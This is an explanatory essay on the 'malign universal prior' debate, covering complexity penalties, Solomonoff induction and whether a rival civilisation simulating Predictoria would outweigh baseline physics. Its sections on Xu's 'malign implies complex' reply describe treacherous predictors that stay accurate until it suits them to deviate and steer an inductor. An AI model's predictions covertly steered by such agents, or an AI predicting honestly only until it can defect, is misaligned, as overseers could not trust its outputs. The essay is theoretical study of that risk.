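# Should an agent conclude that a rival civilisation is simulating it? Complexity penalties and the simulation inference

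## The question and the tools for weighing hypotheses

Two imaginary universes, Predictoria and Adversaria, illustrate a problem in the theory of prediction. A civilisation in Predictoria is trying to forecast its own future from everything it has observed so far. A far more powerful civilisation in Adversaria wants to influence what Predictoria's inhabitants do, but no signal can pass between the universes. The Adversarians instead run a great many simulations of Predictoria, each matching the original down to its inhabitants' experiences, and in some of them they change what happens just after an important decision. Cole Wyeth introduced the names in *Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI* (2025), a defence of a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and returned to the two universes a few months later in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025).

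Tampering with a copy can influence the original. Suppose the government of Predictoria is about to vote on sending out ships to settle other stars, and the Adversarians want to prevent this. They let every copy run untouched up to the vote, and wherever the vote passes, they wreck the ships the following week. In the original, nobody interferes and the ships obey the laws of physics. But the government there has exactly the same memories and measurements as the governments in the copies. If it comes to think that it is probably in a copy, it will expect the ships to fail and may well vote no. The Adversarians would then have prevented the settlement without intervening in the original universe. Philosophers call this kind of influence acausal because it works only through one side's reasoning about the other.

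Wyeth considers both threats and subtler pressure. The inhabitants may guess what the simulators would punish and avoid it, or the simulators may shift the inhabitants' expectations around a pivotal moment, meaning a decision important enough that the simulators want to influence it. In either case, the inhabitants have two hypotheses to compare. On baseline physics, the laws of nature they have observed hold throughout and nobody will intervene. On the rival-simulation hypothesis, they are a copy run by another civilisation that may intervene for its own ends. The two hypotheses differ in their predictions only because of this possible intervention. A copy that nobody ever alters always yields the same observations as the original, so someone who only wants to predict what happens next has no reason to care which one they are in.

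Whether they should conclude that they are in one of the copies depends partly on how probable the rival-simulation hypothesis is before anyone looks for signs of interference, and that prior depends mostly on an Occam-style preference for simpler hypotheses. It also depends on whether observations can count for or against the hypothesis. A pivotal moment that passes without incident seems to be evidence for baseline physics, but its strength depends on what the simulators do with their copies afterwards. The probability alone does not settle how to act. A government could think it quite likely that it is in a copy and still vote as it would have done anyway, for instance because giving in is what makes such simulations worth running. Even a low probability might matter if the threatened punishment were bad enough.

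### Kolmogorov complexity

Everyone in the debate agrees that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. They disagree about which hypothesis is simpler, so "simple" needs an exact meaning. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares two thousand-digit numbers, one made up entirely of 9s and the other random. The phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" completely describes the first in about 25 characters, while the random number has no complete description much shorter than itself. The length of the shortest complete description is therefore a reasonable measure of how complicated a thing is.

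Descriptions in English are too loose for mathematics, and the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov replaced them with computer programs. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program and so can imitate any other computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits $x$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it:

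$$K(x) = \min_p \{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

The conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when the machine already has $y$ as an extra input. It is about equal to $K(x)$ if $y$ is irrelevant to $x$, and small if $y$ contains most of what goes into $x$. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of an environment that repeats one long, intricate sequence. The environment is complex on its own, but its conditional complexity is very low given a single instance of the sequence. Conditional complexity matters for comparing universes because once a program has stated a universe's laws, much of what happens there follows without further description.

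Complexity depends on the choice of universal machine, but the invariance theorem bounds the difference. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that $K_U(x)$ and $K_V(x)$ differ by at most $c$ for every string $x$. To prove this, we put an interpreter for $V$'s programs that runs on $U$ in front of the shortest $V$-program for $x$. The result is a $U$-program for $x$ that is longer by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on $x$. Swapping $U$ and $V$ gives the bound in the other direction.

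But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the constant is small. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that, for any string, some contrived machine gives it a complexity of a single bit. They ask for a "natural" machine, one with no arbitrary string built in, but admit that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". The constant matters little for long strings, but two hypotheses about the same observations may differ in complexity by only a few dozen bits, so the choice of machine can still be disputed.

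### The universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to say how much credence each hypothesis deserves before any data come in. In his scheme a hypothesis is a program, and its weight is 2 to the power of minus its length. The universal prior, $M$, gives a sequence of observations $x$ the combined weight of every program whose output begins with it:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

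The star means that the output starts with $x$ and may continue; the continuation is the prediction. The sum includes only minimal programs, those that would no longer print $x$ if bits were cut off the end, so a program padded with junk is not counted again. $M(x)$ is also the probability that the machine prints something beginning with $x$ when its input bits are chosen by fair coin flips. A particular 100-bit program turns up with probability $2^{-100}$. Every hypothesis that fits the data keeps some weight, however complicated it is, although a long one may keep very little.

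Nearly every argument about Adversaria depends on how a program's length affects its weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and forty divide it by $2^{40}$, about 1.1 trillion. A factor of a trillion therefore corresponds to roughly 40 bits.

Because $M$ is a sum, many long programs can together weigh about as much as one short program. Suppose one program of 1,000 bits and a trillion different programs of 1,040 bits each all print the same observations so far. Each longer program weighs far less than the short one, but together they weigh $10^{12} \times 2^{-1040}$, which is about nine tenths of $2^{-1000}$. A civilisation that runs a trillion copies of somebody else's world is, in effect, trying to exploit this feature of the sum. Whether it succeeds depends on how many extra bits each copy needs.

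An inductor, a system that predicts the next observations by weighing hypotheses against past ones, uses $M$ by discarding programs whose output contradicts the data and keeping the relative weights of the rest. If two programs have both matched everything seen so far and one is ten bits longer, the longer one has 1/1,024 of the other's weight. That ratio will be the same after another million observations on which they agree, and can change only when their outputs differ. Data alone therefore will not change the ratio between baseline physics and any one copy with a fixed moment of intervention until that moment arrives.

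Such a strange-looking prior is worth taking seriously because its total prediction error is bounded. If a computable process with complexity $K(\mu)$ generates the data, the error summed over the entire future is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. Rathmanner and Hutter take results like this to show that Solomonoff essentially solved the problem of induction. But the bound applies only to predictions of observations. The program with the most weight may still misdescribe whatever produces those observations, which might be a simulation run from outside.

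$M$ weights programs by their length alone, regardless of how long they run. A short program may therefore specify simple laws and run a universe for billions of years until intelligent life appears, without losing any weight for the long running time. Wyeth gives this as the reason the problem arises, since a program that described a scheming civilisation directly would be enormously long, but one that lets such a civilisation evolve could be short.

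The other feature is that nobody can compute $M$. The sum has infinitely many terms, and a program that has run for a million years without printing the right output might still print it later. One can approximate the value from below by running more programs for longer, but without ever knowing how much is still missing. Any inhabitant of Predictoria who tries to use $M$ will therefore be using an approximation. Wyeth leaves open whether an argument about the ideal carries over to the approximations.

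### Laws, starting conditions and a pointer

So far, a hypothesis is any program that prints the observations. For an observer inside a universe, a scientific program of this kind needs the laws that take the universe from one state to the next, the starting conditions, and a rule that picks out the observer's data from the resulting history. The rule is needed because the laws and starting conditions reproduce everything that ever happens in Predictoria, while the data are only what one observer has seen.

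The program also needs a pointer, the part that picks out where and when the observations take place and reads them off. Leon Lang notes in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* that a hypothesis has to describe both the universe and the observer's location in time and space. People tend to forget the location because they take their own for granted, but the universal prior $M$ has no location built in. The observations could come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so a program has to use some of its bits to specify that they come from sensors attached to a brain on a particular planet.

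How many bits depends on how easy the place is to describe. To single out one spot among a thousand that nothing else distinguishes takes about 10 bits, and one among a trillion takes about 40. A distinctive spot comes cheaper. "The heaviest star" is a short description however many stars there are. With the conditional notation, the length of a physical hypothesis is roughly

$$K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{start} \mid \text{laws}) + K(\text{pointer} \mid \text{laws, start})$$

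where each term covers only what the earlier ones leave open.

On baseline physics, the three terms are Predictoria's laws, Predictoria's beginning and the observer's address. The rival-simulation hypothesis replaces the first two with Adversaria's laws and beginning, and the address must now locate the observer inside one of Adversaria's computers. If the simulators, their machines and their plans all evolve from those laws and that beginning, they need no terms of their own. Wyeth adds that a full account of an altered copy must also specify when the simulators intervene. It is not obvious which hypothesis has the smaller total. The intuition that a simulator must be an extra, added to a physics that already worked without it, may be right, but showing this requires counting the bits.

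### Bostrom's simulation argument

The best-known argument that people might live in a simulation relies on counting observers, not bits. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001, published in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that at least one of three propositions is true: humanity is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage of mature technology; posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history; or we almost certainly live in a simulation. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform $10^{42}$ operations a second and that a realistic simulation of human history would take between $10^{32}$ and $10^{35}$ operations, so the computer would need at most about a ten-millionth of a second. If a fraction $f$ of civilisations become posthuman and each of these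 runs $N$ ancestor simulations on average, the share of human-like observers who live in simulations is $fN/(fN+1)$. If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman and each of these runs a million simulations, the share is 10,000 in 10,001. The share stays low only if $f$ is minute or $N$ is small, which are the cases described by the first two propositions. Bostrom then applies a principle of indifference: people whose experiences would be the same either way should set their probability of living in a simulation equal to the share of observers who do.

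Bostrom claims only that one of the three holds. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gives the third a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure. He also thinks this possibility should change little about how people live, mainly because we know almost nothing about what posthumans would want.

Adversaria's simulators, unlike Bostrom's, gain nothing from their copies unless the original Predictoria takes seriously the possibility that it is simulated. Bostrom's have no particular need for the inhabitants to suspect anything, and he supposes that they could edit the memory of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or wind the simulation back a few seconds and run it again. The Adversarians also choose whom to copy. An ancestor simulation covers a whole history, whereas a rival with an aim would use its computing power on decision-makers at pivotal moments, so the copies would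 be concentrated where a decision matters most. The rival's motive is also part of the hypothesis, so an inhabitant who could work it out would have some idea which interventions to expect. That removes, or at least weakens, Bostrom's reason for carrying on as usual, though the motive would be hard to work out.

The two arguments also differ in how they compare observers. Bostrom counts people, and his premises about what a mature civilisation could build come from the physics we observe. Adversaria is another universe, perhaps with different laws, and counting people gives no obvious way to weigh a person there against a person here. The universal prior provides a way because it puts every program on a single scale, so the debate about rival simulators has mostly been in terms of $M$.

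### Who holds what

Most of that debate has taken place on the forum LessWrong, which collects the main posts under the heading *malign prior arguments*. A prior is called malign if goal-directed beings inside some of its hypotheses can steer its predictions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior is malign. In his view, a rival universe with simpler laws than the observer's own may provide the shorter explanation of what the observer sees. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the reasoning in more detail, with worked examples.

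Wyeth at first favoured baseline physics, because he thought a simulator was "a pure complexity penalty" unless it helped to explain something already observed. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that Christiano's case never made sense to him. Wei Dai replied to Wyeth in the comments that, counted in bits, the penalty nearly vanishes when both universes have the same laws, so the rival's many copies outweigh the single original. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks Solomonoff induction is unnecessary because a more general argument, based on the number of copies, reaches the same conclusion. Wyeth no longer finds Christiano's argument obviously flawed, but still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

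## The case for baseline physics

Wyeth introduced Predictoria and Adversaria in January 2025 to argue that the Predictorians have little to worry about. Under the universal prior $M$, a program keeps its weight only if it prints the past observations correctly, so events in Adversaria affect $M$'s predictions only if something in Adversaria produces Predictoria's history. The Predictorians' worry must therefore be that they are running on a computer in Adversaria. Wyeth concluded that Christiano's malign prior argument is no stronger than the case for thinking that one lives in a simulation. Ordinary people don't seem to believe that they do. He allowed that more intelligent agents might, and that the first artificial general intelligence might have anthropic grounds for believing it because it would be one of a kind.

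Even then, the Adversarians gain influence only if the Predictorians accept that somebody is simulating them, despite the complexity penalty, and also expect a particular departure from baseline physics. Wyeth doubted they would do either. One simulator may want to stop the settlement ships and another to speed them up, so even a firm believer in simulators might not know which departure to expect. And since nobody can compute $M$, the Predictorians would have to estimate what a civilisation does after billions of years in a universe they have never seen. Wyeth also expected a history without departures to count as evidence against later ones.

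Wyeth thought belief in a simulator had the same problem as belief in God. A deist's God is compatible with any world, and so explains nothing in particular about this one, while a fundamentalist's God implies definite things that observation keeps refuting.

He also complained that nobody had proved a theorem about any of this. That is fair, but it applies to his own objection too, since he did not count the bits either. He has since softened that objection, but it is still the natural place to start, and it can be made exact.

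### The penalty in bits

Let $B$ be a program for baseline physics that is $\ell$ bits long, and let $S$ be the same program with $k$ further bits that describe a simulator. Both print the data $D$ observed so far. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(B)}$$

The first factor on the right compares how well the two hypotheses predict the data. Each program prints $D$ with certainty, so the factor is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Those come from program length:

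$$\frac{P(S)}{P(B)} = \frac{2^{-(\ell + k)}}{2^{-\ell}} = 2^{-k}$$

The odds on the simulator are therefore 1 to $2^k$. The length $\ell$ cancels, so the odds don't depend on how simple Predictoria's physics is. If the description of the simulators fitted into 20 characters of eight bits each, which is very generous, $k$ would be 160 and the odds about 1 to $1.5 \times 10^{48}$.

On the present assumptions, the many copies the Adversarians run cannot make up the loss. Each copy needs some bits of its own to distinguish it from the others. If no copy's label is the beginning of another's, the labels' weights add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), so all the copies together have at most $2^{-k}$ of the weight of $B$, however many there are. A trillion copies with 40 extra bits each can nearly match the original only if all 40 bits distinguish the copies and none describe the simulators.

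So the argument is valid, and it is very strong if $S$ contains $B$, meaning that the program must specify Predictoria's laws and initial conditions in full, and then the simulators' universe as well. This assumption is plainly true of a demon that somebody adds to physics by hand, because the demon does not arise from the laws and every fact about it takes extra bits to specify.

But a program for Adversaria need not have this form. If the simulators evolve from Adversaria's laws and build the copy themselves, the program never has to state Predictoria's laws separately. In that case $k$ is the difference between two totals, and it may not be large or even positive. Dai's answer to Wyeth relies on this point. A defender of baseline physics can reply that the program must still specify Predictoria's details somehow. If the Adversarians simulate a vast range of worlds, a pointer to Predictoria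 may take almost as many bits as a description of it. That would restore much of the penalty, but it would have to be shown by calculating the pointer's length, not assumed because a simulator is something extra.

### Whether a simulator would explain what people observe

So far we have granted that the two hypotheses fit the data equally well, but philosophers who defend ordinary beliefs against scepticism have long questioned this kind of assumption. Their usual example is a brain in a vat whose experiences are fed to it by scientists using a computer. Vogel (2019), in *Is Cartesian Skepticism Too Cartesian?*, states a principle that makes the example troubling: if someone's evidence supports two incompatible claims equally well, that person knows neither. In a related case of his, Rex and Homer are twins who are identical down to the last molecule, so someone who sees Homer cannot tell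 by looking that he isn't Rex. A life in Predictoria and a life in a faithful copy would be just as hard to tell apart, so a Predictorian who wants to believe in baseline physics needs something to separate them.

One possible argument for baseline physics appeals to explanation. Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, defended the view that the ordinary world accounts for our experiences better than its sceptical rivals do. Beebe (2017), in *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*, quotes an earlier statement of this view, in which the sceptic offers "a less simple hypothesis" than common sense. This is close to Wyeth's penalty but lacks its exact measure of simplicity.

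Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, goes further and denies that the two hypotheses predict our experience equally well. If we say only that a computer is stimulating a brain in a vat, the brain could have any sequence of experiences, and almost all possible sequences are noise. To illustrate this, Huemer had a computer generate 200 pictures, each a grid of a thousand by a thousand randomly coloured pixels. Every one looked like static. On this broad version of the hypothesis, an orderly stream of tables, trees and conversations would be extremely unlikely.

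The sceptic can answer that scientists don't choose experiences at random. Huemer therefore asks what kind of scientists would produce a life like ours. They might want the brain to feel pleasure, or to amuse themselves, or to see what their own future could be like. Few purposes we can think of would lead them to create a flawless experience of an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century. Their equipment would also have to run without noticeable delays, and their software would have to show no bugs, despite being far more complicated than any we know of. Huemer thinks only a very small share of possible scientists fit this description, though he gives no figure.

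Of course the sceptic can build the right scientists into the hypothesis. The narrow version says that the brain is in a vat *and* that its operators are simulating an ordinary life perfectly. It predicts our experience well, but its prior is lower:

$$P(\text{vat and ordinary life}) = P(\text{vat}) \times P(\text{ordinary life} \mid \text{vat})$$

If one vat in a million would yield an ordinary life, the broad version loses a factor of a million in its likelihood, and the narrow version loses the same factor in its prior. Either way, the loss is about 20 bits. The broad version has the same fault as Wyeth's deism. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Huemer responds to readers who wanted to compare the real world with a simulation of the real world. He says there is "no free lunch", because an added assumption cuts the prior by at least as much as it raises the likelihood.

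The real-world hypothesis also needs an assumption, because a real world could be chaotic, and accurate perception of chaos would look like static too. Huemer accepts this and lets the hypothesis include lasting objects that obey laws. The brain-in-a-vat hypothesis has to make the same assumption, because the brain, the vat and the computer are also lasting objects that obey laws. With that assumption, the real-world hypothesis predicts orderly experience, while the vat hypothesis still allows almost any experience.

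Less of this carries over to Adversaria than one might expect, because the Adversarians have a reason to copy ordinary life exactly. A copy full of glitches or endless pleasure would not put its inhabitants in the original's position, so the rival-simulation hypothesis predicts dull, lawful experience up to the pivotal moment. Huemer's question then becomes how often a civilisation with such computers would use them this way. If one in a thousand did, the hypothesis would lose ten bits, far fewer than it would take to describe a simulator from scratch.

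Huemer would treat a strange mechanism that could produce only experiences more or less like ours as a new theory about the world, like Copernicus's, rather than as a sceptical scenario. Copernicus contradicted what everybody seemed to see, but his theory predicted that the planets should sometimes appear to move backwards, and it would have been open to doubt if they didn't. The rival-simulation hypothesis would deserve the same treatment if simple laws regularly led to civilisations that copy others at pivotal moments. Nobody has shown that they do. Until somebody does, the rival's motive is one more stipulation, and it lowers the hypothesis's prior probability, as stipulation does for the narrow vat hypothesis.

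### Who would run the copies

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, presses the question of motive harder. The usual case for taking simulations seriously is supposed to rest on our own picture of what is scientifically possible and what intelligent agents are likely to want. He argues that its defenders therefore cannot fall back on "who knows why they'd do it?" when that picture supplies no motive. He goes through the likely reasons and finds them poor. Researchers would have little need to simulate a whole world when a small part of one would do. As recreation, a world with this much suffering would be rather sadistic. The machines in *The Matrix* keep people as a source of electricity, but people have to eat, and it makes no sense to use up the chemical energy stored in food to get electricity from them.

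Chalmers, who had put the probability that we live in a simulation at "at least 25 percent or so", thinks the motive for running simulations is obvious. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) points out that people already run them for science, engineering and prediction. A civilisation that could easily simulate whole universes would learn a great deal by varying their laws. He also notes that arguments such as Bostrom's already include simulators losing interest as one of the alternatives in their conclusion. In his view, Godfrey-Smith has picked this alternative without giving much reason to prefer it.

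The rival-simulation hypothesis at least gives the simulators a motive. The malign prior argument adds up the weight of every program, including programs for universes whose inhabitants we know nothing about, instead of inferring simulators from our science. Godfrey-Smith's demand that the case follow from our own picture therefore doesn't apply directly. But this also means that our physics and history no longer provide evidence about what the simulators can build or would want to do. Anyone who argues from $M$ has to show that simple universes tend to contain such civilisations, and so far the support for this has come from intuition.

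Godfrey-Smith also doubts that software could have experiences like ours. He would bet that consciousness depends on physical details of the brain, including slow electrical oscillations that spread across many neurons. These oscillations influence when each neuron fires, and the same firing can belong to different patterns depending on its timing. A computer could store numbers that represent the oscillations without containing anything like them. If he is right, convincing simulations would need living tissue, and running large numbers of them would take too many resources.

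Chalmers replies that brains are noisy, so nothing in them can depend on perfect timing, and a simulation needs to be only as precise as the noise allows. A computer's parts also affect one another in real patterns, so it can reproduce the structure of an oscillation as well as represent it. He doesn't claim to have settled the matter. But if there is even a 10% chance that humanlike simulated minds are possible, and an independent 10% chance that someone would make many of them, there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. He thinks that is enough to take the possibility seriously.

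Godfrey-Smith (2025) accepts the first figure and rejects the second. Simulating billions of people in fine detail, down to hot showers and skateboard crashes, would be very hard, and the harder it is, the more determined the simulators would have to be. In *Simulation Scenarios*, he calls this "extremely unlikely", by which he means less likely than 10% or 1%. Their disagreement is mostly about how hard such a simulation would be and whether anyone would be motivated to run it. Neither offers a calculation that would settle the question.

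Doubts about whether copies are conscious make no difference to someone who reasons with $M$. If Adversaria's computers reproduce everything the Predictorians measure and write down, the program keeps its full weight even if nobody in the copy feels anything. The doubts matter more to a Predictorian who asks whether she is in a copy. If copies have no experience, her having experience shows that she is in the original. But a copy would produce the same sentence about itself, so the argument can reassure only someone who is already confident that she has experience.

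A further difficulty, Godfrey-Smith argues, is that suspecting a simulation means suspecting that one's memories are fabricated and one's background knowledge is worthless. The simulators might rewrite everybody's past every night, as in the film *Dark City*. An agent with this suspicion would then also lose any grounds for guessing who the simulators are and what they want.

Chalmers thinks this makes simulations sound far more deceptive than they need be. In *Structuralism as a response to skepticism* (2018), he argues that most of our ordinary beliefs would still be true in a simulation, because physical theories describe a structure that a simulation can also have. On his view, a simulated table is a real table made of something unexpected. Someone could then suspect she is in a simulation and still trust her memories and her science. Godfrey-Smith agrees, but asks what reason she would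 have to trust them if hidden agents with unknown motives controlled them.

If the Adversarians are simulating Predictoria, a copy is useful to them only if its inhabitants remember what the originals remember. Until the intervention, the inhabitants' memories are therefore as good a guide to Predictoria's history as the originals' are. This reason for trusting them no longer applies after the intervention. Godfrey-Smith thinks that people who stop trusting their memories cannot reason their way to any picture of the world, including ordinary physics. His argument may therefore weaken the case for a simulator without strengthening the case for baseline physics, which still depends on the two hypotheses' priors and on how well they predict.

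### Whether a later deviation costs extra bits

The other argument from length is that the intervention itself seems to require extra bits. A treacherous predictor, which is right about the first $N$ observations and then deliberately goes wrong, looks like an accurate predictor with an added instruction. That instruction has to specify $N$ and what to do afterwards. A distinctive moment, like a distinctive place, takes fewer bits to specify, so Wyeth thought that departures at simple times were the least unlikely. An accurate predictor needs none of these bits, so it should always outweigh the corresponding treacherous one.

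*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* calls this objection "malign implies complex" and rejects it. Xu answers that the program contains the laws and starting conditions of a universe in which intelligent beings evolve, and need not contain the instruction itself. These beings work out that someone may be using the universal prior, that only accurate predictions will give them influence over it, and that they can use this influence later. They predict accurately until it suits them to stop. Their plan follows from the laws, as their anatomy does, so the program needs no extra bits for it.

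A process can change its behaviour without an instruction to change. Suppose a program runs through the numbers $n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ and prints "yes" if $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime and "no" if it isn't. It prints "yes" forty times in a row, then prints its first "no" at $n = 40$, where the formula gives 1,681, which is $41 \times 41$. The program contains neither the number 40 nor an instruction to switch there.

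The example also shows that Xu's answer establishes little by itself. A program that prints "yes" forever is even shorter, and after forty matches it would have most of the weight. Xu's answer removes the complexity penalty for the deviation, but a program that includes the deviation must still specify the universe that produces it. Predictoria's physics may or may not be simpler than baseline physics, but specifying it certainly takes a longer program than printing "yes" forever.

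The timing of the intervention can also add complexity. If the Adversarians treat all their copies alike, the timing follows from their decision and adds none. But if they alter different copies at different moments, a full account has to include a pointer to the observer's copy, and the timing adds to the complexity of that pointer.

Xu's answer does refute the claim that a treacherous predictor must always be longer than an honest one. The claim holds if we start from Predictoria's physics and add a betrayal, but if we start from Adversaria, the simulators intervene by default, and an honest version of the program would need extra code to stop them.

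## The case that the rival's copies outweigh the original

Dai's reply to Wyeth is a short comment, which Wyeth quotes at length in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Dai assumes that Predictoria and Adversaria have the same laws of physics and differ, if at all, in how they start. Adversaria's civilisation has colonised its whole universe and can run a trillion simulations of Predictoria in parallel. For simplicity, he makes each simulation a full-scale physical reconstruction of the planet, with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. He then compares the shortest program for the original with the shortest program for one of the copies:

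$$\text{original:}\quad K(P) + K(\text{ICs}_P \mid P) + K(\text{Ptr}_P \mid \dots)$$

$$\text{copy:}\quad K(P) + K(\text{ICs}_A \mid P) + K(\text{Ptr}_{Sim} \mid \dots)$$

$P$ stands for the shared laws, so the first term is the same on both lines and cancels. (A rival universe with simpler laws would have a head start here, but Dai doesn't need one.) The other two terms are the costs of the starting conditions and the pointer, and the dots stand for everything the program has stated by then. $\text{Ptr}_P$ picks out the planet Predictoria in its own universe, and $\text{Ptr}_{Sim}$ picks out one of the reconstructions in Adversaria's. The extra length of the copy's program is therefore

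$$\big[K(\text{ICs}_A \mid P) - K(\text{ICs}_P \mid P)\big] + \big[K(\text{Ptr}_{Sim} \mid \dots) - K(\text{Ptr}_P \mid \dots)\big]$$

and Dai thinks this is close to zero.

Neither line has a term for the simulators, their computers or their nanobots, because these all evolve from $P$ and $\text{ICs}_A$, just as Predictoria's government and settlement ships evolve from $P$ and $\text{ICs}_P$. In Dai's count, Wyeth's complexity penalty reduces to the information needed to specify initial conditions that lead to simulators, plus any difference between the pointers.

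Dai assumes universes that are deterministic and don't branch, which avoids two problems for this way of counting that Hal Finney (2005) describes in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*. If quantum events are truly random, a program that reproduces one particular history needs fresh random bits for every event and becomes enormous. If the universe instead splits at every quantum event, as in the many-worlds interpretation, the program stays short, but the pointer becomes enormous because it has to specify the observer's branch. Finney also expects a miniaturised or greatly speeded-up mind to have less weight than an ordinary one, which would count against copies that run on small, fast computers but not against a full-scale reconstruction.

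If each copy has about the same weight as the original, a trillion copies far outweigh it, and the Predictorians should expect constant departures from baseline physics. Wyeth had objected that different simulators may push in different directions. Dai grants this, but he thinks the Predictorians would have strong reason to work out how the pushes are distributed and shouldn't assume that they cancel out. Wyeth partly concedes the point in the discussion under his later post, where he says that even simulators who fail to coordinate may have enough in common to push the same way. Dai also argues that the simulators could keep restarting their copies, so that an uneventful history would not make the hypothesis less probable.

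### How often a Predictoria becomes an Adversaria

Dai himself states a further premise, in a parenthesis, that the combined weight of civilisations like Adversaria must not be much less than that of civilisations like Predictoria. This requires that running such simulations be a convergent outcome, one that civilisations tend to reach from many different beginnings. A civilisation that reaches Predictoria's stage must be fairly likely to go on to develop the technology and want to use it this way. Some will decide against it and others will be prevented, but Dai thinks the number of copies from the rest more than makes up for them.

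The premise is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that the Adversaria-like civilisations together have a fraction $c$ of the weight of the Predictoria-like ones, that each runs $N$ copies, and that they spread these copies over their targets in proportion to the targets' weights. If pointing to a copy costs the same as pointing to an original, the copies of any one Predictoria outweigh it by $cN$ to 1. With $c$ at one in a thousand and $N$ at a trillion, that is a billion to one. The product has the same form as Bostrom's $fN$, with program weights in place of a head count. (A more general argument counts copies without using the universal prior at all.)

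Nobody has estimated $c$, but because the two universes share their laws, the Predictorians have some evidence about it. They can ask whether their own civilisation is on the way to building such simulations, and whether it would want to. This partly answers the complaint that an argument from $M$ leaves us with no evidence about the simulators, but it also opens the premise to doubts about motive. Wyeth points out that an Adversaria has to care very much about influencing universes it can never reach, and he suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake. If he is right, and if civilisations tend to outgrow their mistakes, the ones with the most computing power may be the least interested in using it to run such simulations.

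A large $N$ makes up for a small $c$, but nothing makes up for a $c$ of zero. The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, makes the corresponding point about Bostrom. Nobody has shown that such simulations are technically possible, so a calculation should average over the hypothesis that they are and the hypothesis that they aren't. He finds that the probability of being simulated then stays below 50% and only tends towards it as the number of simulations goes to infinity. Starting with even odds on the two hypotheses gives this limit directly:

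$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \frac{N}{N+1} < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A Predictorian who gives even odds on whether the laws $P$ ever produce an Adversaria could use the same calculation. An ideal inductor would not share her doubt, because it traces every program to its consequences and so would know what follows from the laws. The 50% limit also depends on her not treating a hypothesis as more likely because it contains more observers like her, and some theories of anthropic reasoning say that she should.

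### Whether a trillion copies count a trillion times

We grant the convergence premise for now. The multiplication by $N$ depends on how a program points to a copy. The following numbers are invented for illustration. They leave out the complexity of the laws and of Predictoria's own starting conditions, which would add the same amount to each number.

Suppose first that every pointer is a raw address. A raw address works like a map reference: it gives a position in space and time and says nothing about what is there. Let addresses take 80 bits in both universes, and let Adversaria's starting conditions take 20 bits more than Predictoria's. The original then has weight $2^{-80}$. A single copy has weight $2^{-100}$, about a millionth of that. But if the Adversarians run $2^{40}$ copies, roughly a trillion, each copy has its own address and therefore its own program, and the total is

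$$2^{40} \times 2^{-100} = 2^{-60}$$

The copies win by $2^{20}$ to 1, or about a million to one. This is Dai's argument, and the arithmetic is right.

The copies' combined weight still depends on the proportion of Adversaria they occupy. Finney describes a rule, which he credits to an earlier proposal by Dai, that a universe's contribution to an observer's weight is the universe's own weight multiplied by the fraction of its resources that go into that observer. In the example, Adversaria's weight is $2^{-20}$ and the copies occupy $2^{40}$ of its $2^{80}$ places, so the rule gives $2^{-20} \times 2^{-40} = 2^{-60}$, as before. If Adversaria had a million times as many places, each address would take 20 more bits, and the same trillion copies would together only equal the original's weight.

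Pointers don't have to be raw addresses, however. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, cautions that the locating program need not just copy out a stretch of the universe's history. It can carry out any computation on that history, so it can search for something that fits a description. Suppose that specifying "the place where this inductor runs" takes 50 bits in Predictoria. The original's weight then rises from $2^{-80}$ to about $2^{-50}$, because the inductor is distinctive enough that describing it takes fewer bits than giving its coordinates.

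The copies gain from descriptions too. A civilisation that has filled its universe with simulations has made them easy to describe, so let "a simulation site" cost only 35 bits in Adversaria. But $N$ sites fit that description, and the program still has to say which one it means. Numbering them costs $\log_2 N$ bits. With the 20 bits for starting conditions, each copy costs $55 + \log_2 N$ bits, and together they weigh

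$$N \times 2^{-(55 + \log_2 N)} = 2^{-55}$$

Each new copy adds a program to the sum, but it also makes every copy's number longer. These two effects cancel exactly, so the sum doesn't depend on the number of copies.

$M$ sums the weights of all programs, including those that use raw addresses, so the total for the copies is $2^{-55} + N \times 2^{-100}$. Leuenberger's formula for the probability of a mental state has the same structure. It multiplies the weight of a universe's history by the combined weight of all programs that extract that state from the history, whatever method they use. With $2^{40}$ copies, the total is only slightly above $2^{-55}$, and the original outweighs the copies by about 31 to 1. Doubling the number of copies lowers the ratio to about 30 to 1.

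| Copies in Adversaria | Raw addresses only | Raw addresses and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | original, about a million to 1 | original, 32 to 1 |
| $2^{40}$ | copies, about a million to 1 | original, 31 to 1 |
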